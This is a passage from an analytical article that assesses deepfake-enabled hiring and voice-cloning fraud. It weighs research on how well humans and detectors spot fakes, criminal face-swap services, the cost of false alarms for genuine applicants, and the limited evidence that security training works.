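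Passkeys help only with people a company already knows. A passkey might have kept Moore out of Gault's LinkedIn account, but Jack Morris could have set one up as easily as anyone else. Moore told Smashing Security that companies should never hire someone entirely remotely. If a candidate lives too far away, he suggests paying a third party in the candidate's country to meet them.

### Do people notice?

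*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes an experiment that resembles what happened to Sally. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 people with commercial software, then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips were of the same person, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners rarely confused two real people with similar voices, so they weren't just saying yes to every pair.

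The researchers asked another 300 listeners whether single clips were real or AI-generated. These listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used an online game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people. Their players did better and caught 71% of the fakes, but only 61% of those made with commercial services, which are what an amateur would probably use. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning.)

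None of this evidence quite matches Sally's situation. She knew Harry's voice, which should have helped her, but she also had his phone number and a believable story to go on, and nobody had asked her to judge a recording. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) similarly complains that most listening tests use short clips without context, so researchers know little about how a fake voice works within a scam.

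Results for video vary a lot. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies that found people were 55.5% accurate across all kinds of deepfake, barely better than guessing. But in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants recognised 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both kinds of video, so their confidence was a poor guide to when they were wrong.

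If the 72% figure held for job interviews, and each of the three people who interviewed Jack judged him independently, all three would have missed the fake only about 2% of the time. Moore may have been lucky or had a better fake, but I think his own explanation is more likely, that people don't expect a deepfake. Participants in these experiments know that some of the videos are fake, whereas Jack's interviewers were assessing whether he could sell.

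Some recruiters have spotted fakes. Bettina Liporazzi, who hires for a digital studio called Make, interviewed a supposed software engineer in March 2025. According to Fortune's *A recruiter agreed to interview what seemed like a desperate job candidate* (2025), the candidate first said the camera was broken, then appeared with a face distorted at the edges and a mouth out of sync with the words. When Liporazzi asked the candidate to wave a hand in front of their face, the candidate left the call at once. But she had recently seen a LinkedIn post about a similar case and said she might not have noticed otherwise, which fits Moore's explanation quite well.

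About 17% of hiring managers surveyed by the careers site Resume Genius said they had met candidates who used deepfakes in video interviews (Fortune, 2025). The survey can't measure how many fakes go undetected, because managers can't report the ones they missed. Pindrop, a voice-security company, looked for fakes among its own applicants. It examined 300 of the 800 or more applicants for one job and found that over 100 had invented identities, according to GetReal Security's *Meet the deepfake fraudster who applied to work at a deepfake specialist*. Pindrop and GetReal Security both sell protection against this kind of fraud, and many of those applicants may have faked only their paperwork.

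Other companies found out only after hiring the worker. KnowBe4, which sells security training, hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity. Sievers describes what appears to be the same case, and quotes the employer as saying it had interviewed the man, checked his background and verified his references. He began uploading malware as soon as his work laptop arrived, and the company says it reacted within minutes. Sievers also describes an IT worker who spent four months downloading his employer's data. After the firm dismissed him, it received emails demanding a six-figure ransom.

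The FBI had warned about North Korean applicants as early as 2022. Sievers doesn't say that either man wore a false face, so these cases support Moore's advice about hiring more than his warnings about deepfakes.

### How long do the warning signs last?

Liporazzi's hand test may already be out of date. Moore told Smashing Security that a year earlier, a hand near his face would make his software fail and show his real face. Now the software goes back a couple of seconds and freezes, which looks like a bad connection. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* reports a similar result with Haotian AI, a Chinese real-time face-swap tool whose sellers market it to scammers. On a Teams call, someone using the reporter's face pinched a cheek, covered the nose and stroked the chin without disrupting the swap.

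Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) nevertheless lists staff training first among its countermeasures. It wants people to learn common deepfake faults, such as visible joins at the edge of the face, blurred teeth and a metallic voice. Sievers quotes the BSI as saying that knowing them "can significantly improve the ability to detect fakes".

ESET publishes a similar list, which Sievers attributes to Moore. It includes overly smooth skin, odd blinking and lips that don't match the sound. ESET promises that readers of the guide will be able to spot deepfakes "from miles away", but on the same page its director of AI, Juraj Jánošík, predicts that even experienced users will struggle to spot them within a few years at most. Jánošík's view is much closer to what Moore says in interviews.

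The BSI seems too optimistic about training, at least for voices. Müller and Choong told their players the right answer after every clip, yet accuracy rose only from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players quitting. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes another large experiment in which hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. A list of faults is still worth ten minutes of a recruiter's time, since a single post helped Liporazzi, but a company shouldn't rely on such a list.

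Moore is also wary of detection software, saying a program that recognises a fake now might pass the same kind of video as genuine a few months later. The evidence is mixed. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time in 2026, almost the same as the 95.5% in their 2021 study, although the fakes had become much more varied. But its accuracy fell to about 84% on voices from one of the newer kinds of model, and the researchers warn that detectors often do badly on fakes unlike those in their training data.

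Two other results support Moore. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged videos that included new kinds of partial fake and were right 75.3% of the time, better than every automated detector in the comparison. 虎嗅网's *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on 404 Media's investigation, reports that the detection model Xception classed nearly all of Haotian AI's samples as real. Detectors can probably keep up for a while if someone keeps retraining them, but a company that buys one and never updates it will be vulnerable to newer fakes.

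### Deepfakes for sale

In July 2024 Moore told Sievers that criminals "will certainly soon be offering" deepfakes as a service. He was right, but they had already started. Haotian AI's cryptocurrency wallet has taken in more than $4 million since October 2023, nine months before his forecast, according to 虎嗅网. Nearly 2,000 people have bought the software, which costs $1,998 a year, plus $498 for a custom face. The total is about one year's subscription per buyer, so the figures are consistent.

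The sellers have kept adding to the service. In July 2025 they launched a free tool on the messaging app Telegram for swapping faces in still pictures, and it had over 21,000 members by the time Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025) described it. 虎嗅网 reports that in April 2026 they began offering a way to get past banks' face checks, something Moore had shown to be possible in his own test.

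Criminals can also buy the rest of a persona. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Web fraud enters a new age* that complete synthetic identities were on sale for as little as $200. Buying one might save a fraudster some of the four or five months that Moore spent preparing Jackie, but it wouldn't provide his ability to talk his way through an interview. Sandle (2026), in *AI-as-a-service*, describes a criminal market in which people share tools, prompts and access instead of developing their own AI.

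Demand seems to be growing too. In *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations* (2026), Fadilpašić reported a sharp rise in discussion of such services, and Open Measures' *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* found romance scammers discussing face swaps and voice clones. Criminals do offer the service, which is all Moore predicted. Online discussion is a poor measure of crime, though, and even sales figures don't show how many victims lost money.

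### What about honest applicants?

Graham Cluley, who presents Smashing Security, objected to Moore that if recruiters become suspicious of every glitch, they may reject real people with cheap webcams, poor lighting or unfamiliar accents.

Müller and Choong's results suggest that he is right to worry. Their players judged real voices correctly only 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7% in 2021, while their success with fakes hardly changed. The researchers conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech, though some of the real recordings came from newer collections, which may explain part of the drop. They also cite research showing that preconceptions about accents and background noise mislead listeners, as Cluley feared.

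Detection software wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose a company screened 1,000 applicants, ten of them fake, with a detector that was right 94.5% of the time for both real and fake applicants. It would catch about nine fakes and wrongly flag about 54 real applicants.

Moore replied that he would start arranging to meet people in person when a case is doubtful. He doesn't object to the first or even the second interview being online. This is a good answer if a company meets everyone it wants to hire, because nobody then has to decide whether a blurred face comes from a deepfake or a bad camera. It doesn't help applicants whom a recruiter has already rejected.

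Lana Kersanava, a recruiter in Sydney, ended one interview after about five minutes because she realised she was talking to an AI avatar. Semafor's *AI avatars enter the job interview* (2026) reports that she had three such candidates, all non-native speakers trying to make up for their English, not North Korean agents. They had still misled her about how well they spoke, which matters for an English-speaking job.

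Meeting people also costs money, and Moore admits that large companies have told him they can't bring in contractors from all over the world. Even a meeting may not be enough. Ben Walker of Glider, an interview-software company, told HR Brew that some job seekers hire professionals to do their interviews for them. A stand-in could attend in person, so the employer would also need to check that the same person turns up for work.

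### What Moore's successes can't show

Moore's demonstrations show that these tricks can work, but not how likely a company is to fall for one. He tried each deception on one company or one person's contacts, without a comparison group. He is the main source for his successes, and nobody knows how often he failed.

A single successful scam can be misleading, as a large trial of scam emails shows. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, examines ten fake scam emails that a Californian healthcare organisation sent to over 19,500 employees during eight months of 2023. Dull emails fooled only 1% or 2% of recipients, while others fooled more than 30%. Moore chose stories to suit his targets, so his success probably depended as much on his skill in choosing them as on AI.

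### Does training change what people do?

Moore thinks that staging a break-in makes people more willing to change, but the same trial gives some reason to doubt that the effect lasts. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training, which appeared when they clicked on a bad link, or to a control group that saw only an error page. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The employees' annual security course, supplied by KnowBe4, made no clear difference, however recently they had taken it.

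More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users finished the material. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later scam, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a plain warning email worked as well as training, which suggests that people mainly benefit from a reminder.

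The trial involved emails, not cloned voices or fake faces, and a talk by Moore is surely more memorable than a web page that someone closes after ten seconds. But people can forget an entertaining talk too. A talk may be most likely to do lasting good if it persuades a boss to change the rules, for example by requiring a second person to ring back before any large payment. Staff can follow that rule without being able to recognise a deepfake.

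Harry's company and Gault's both took action afterwards, but Moore doesn't report trying to fool either firm again.
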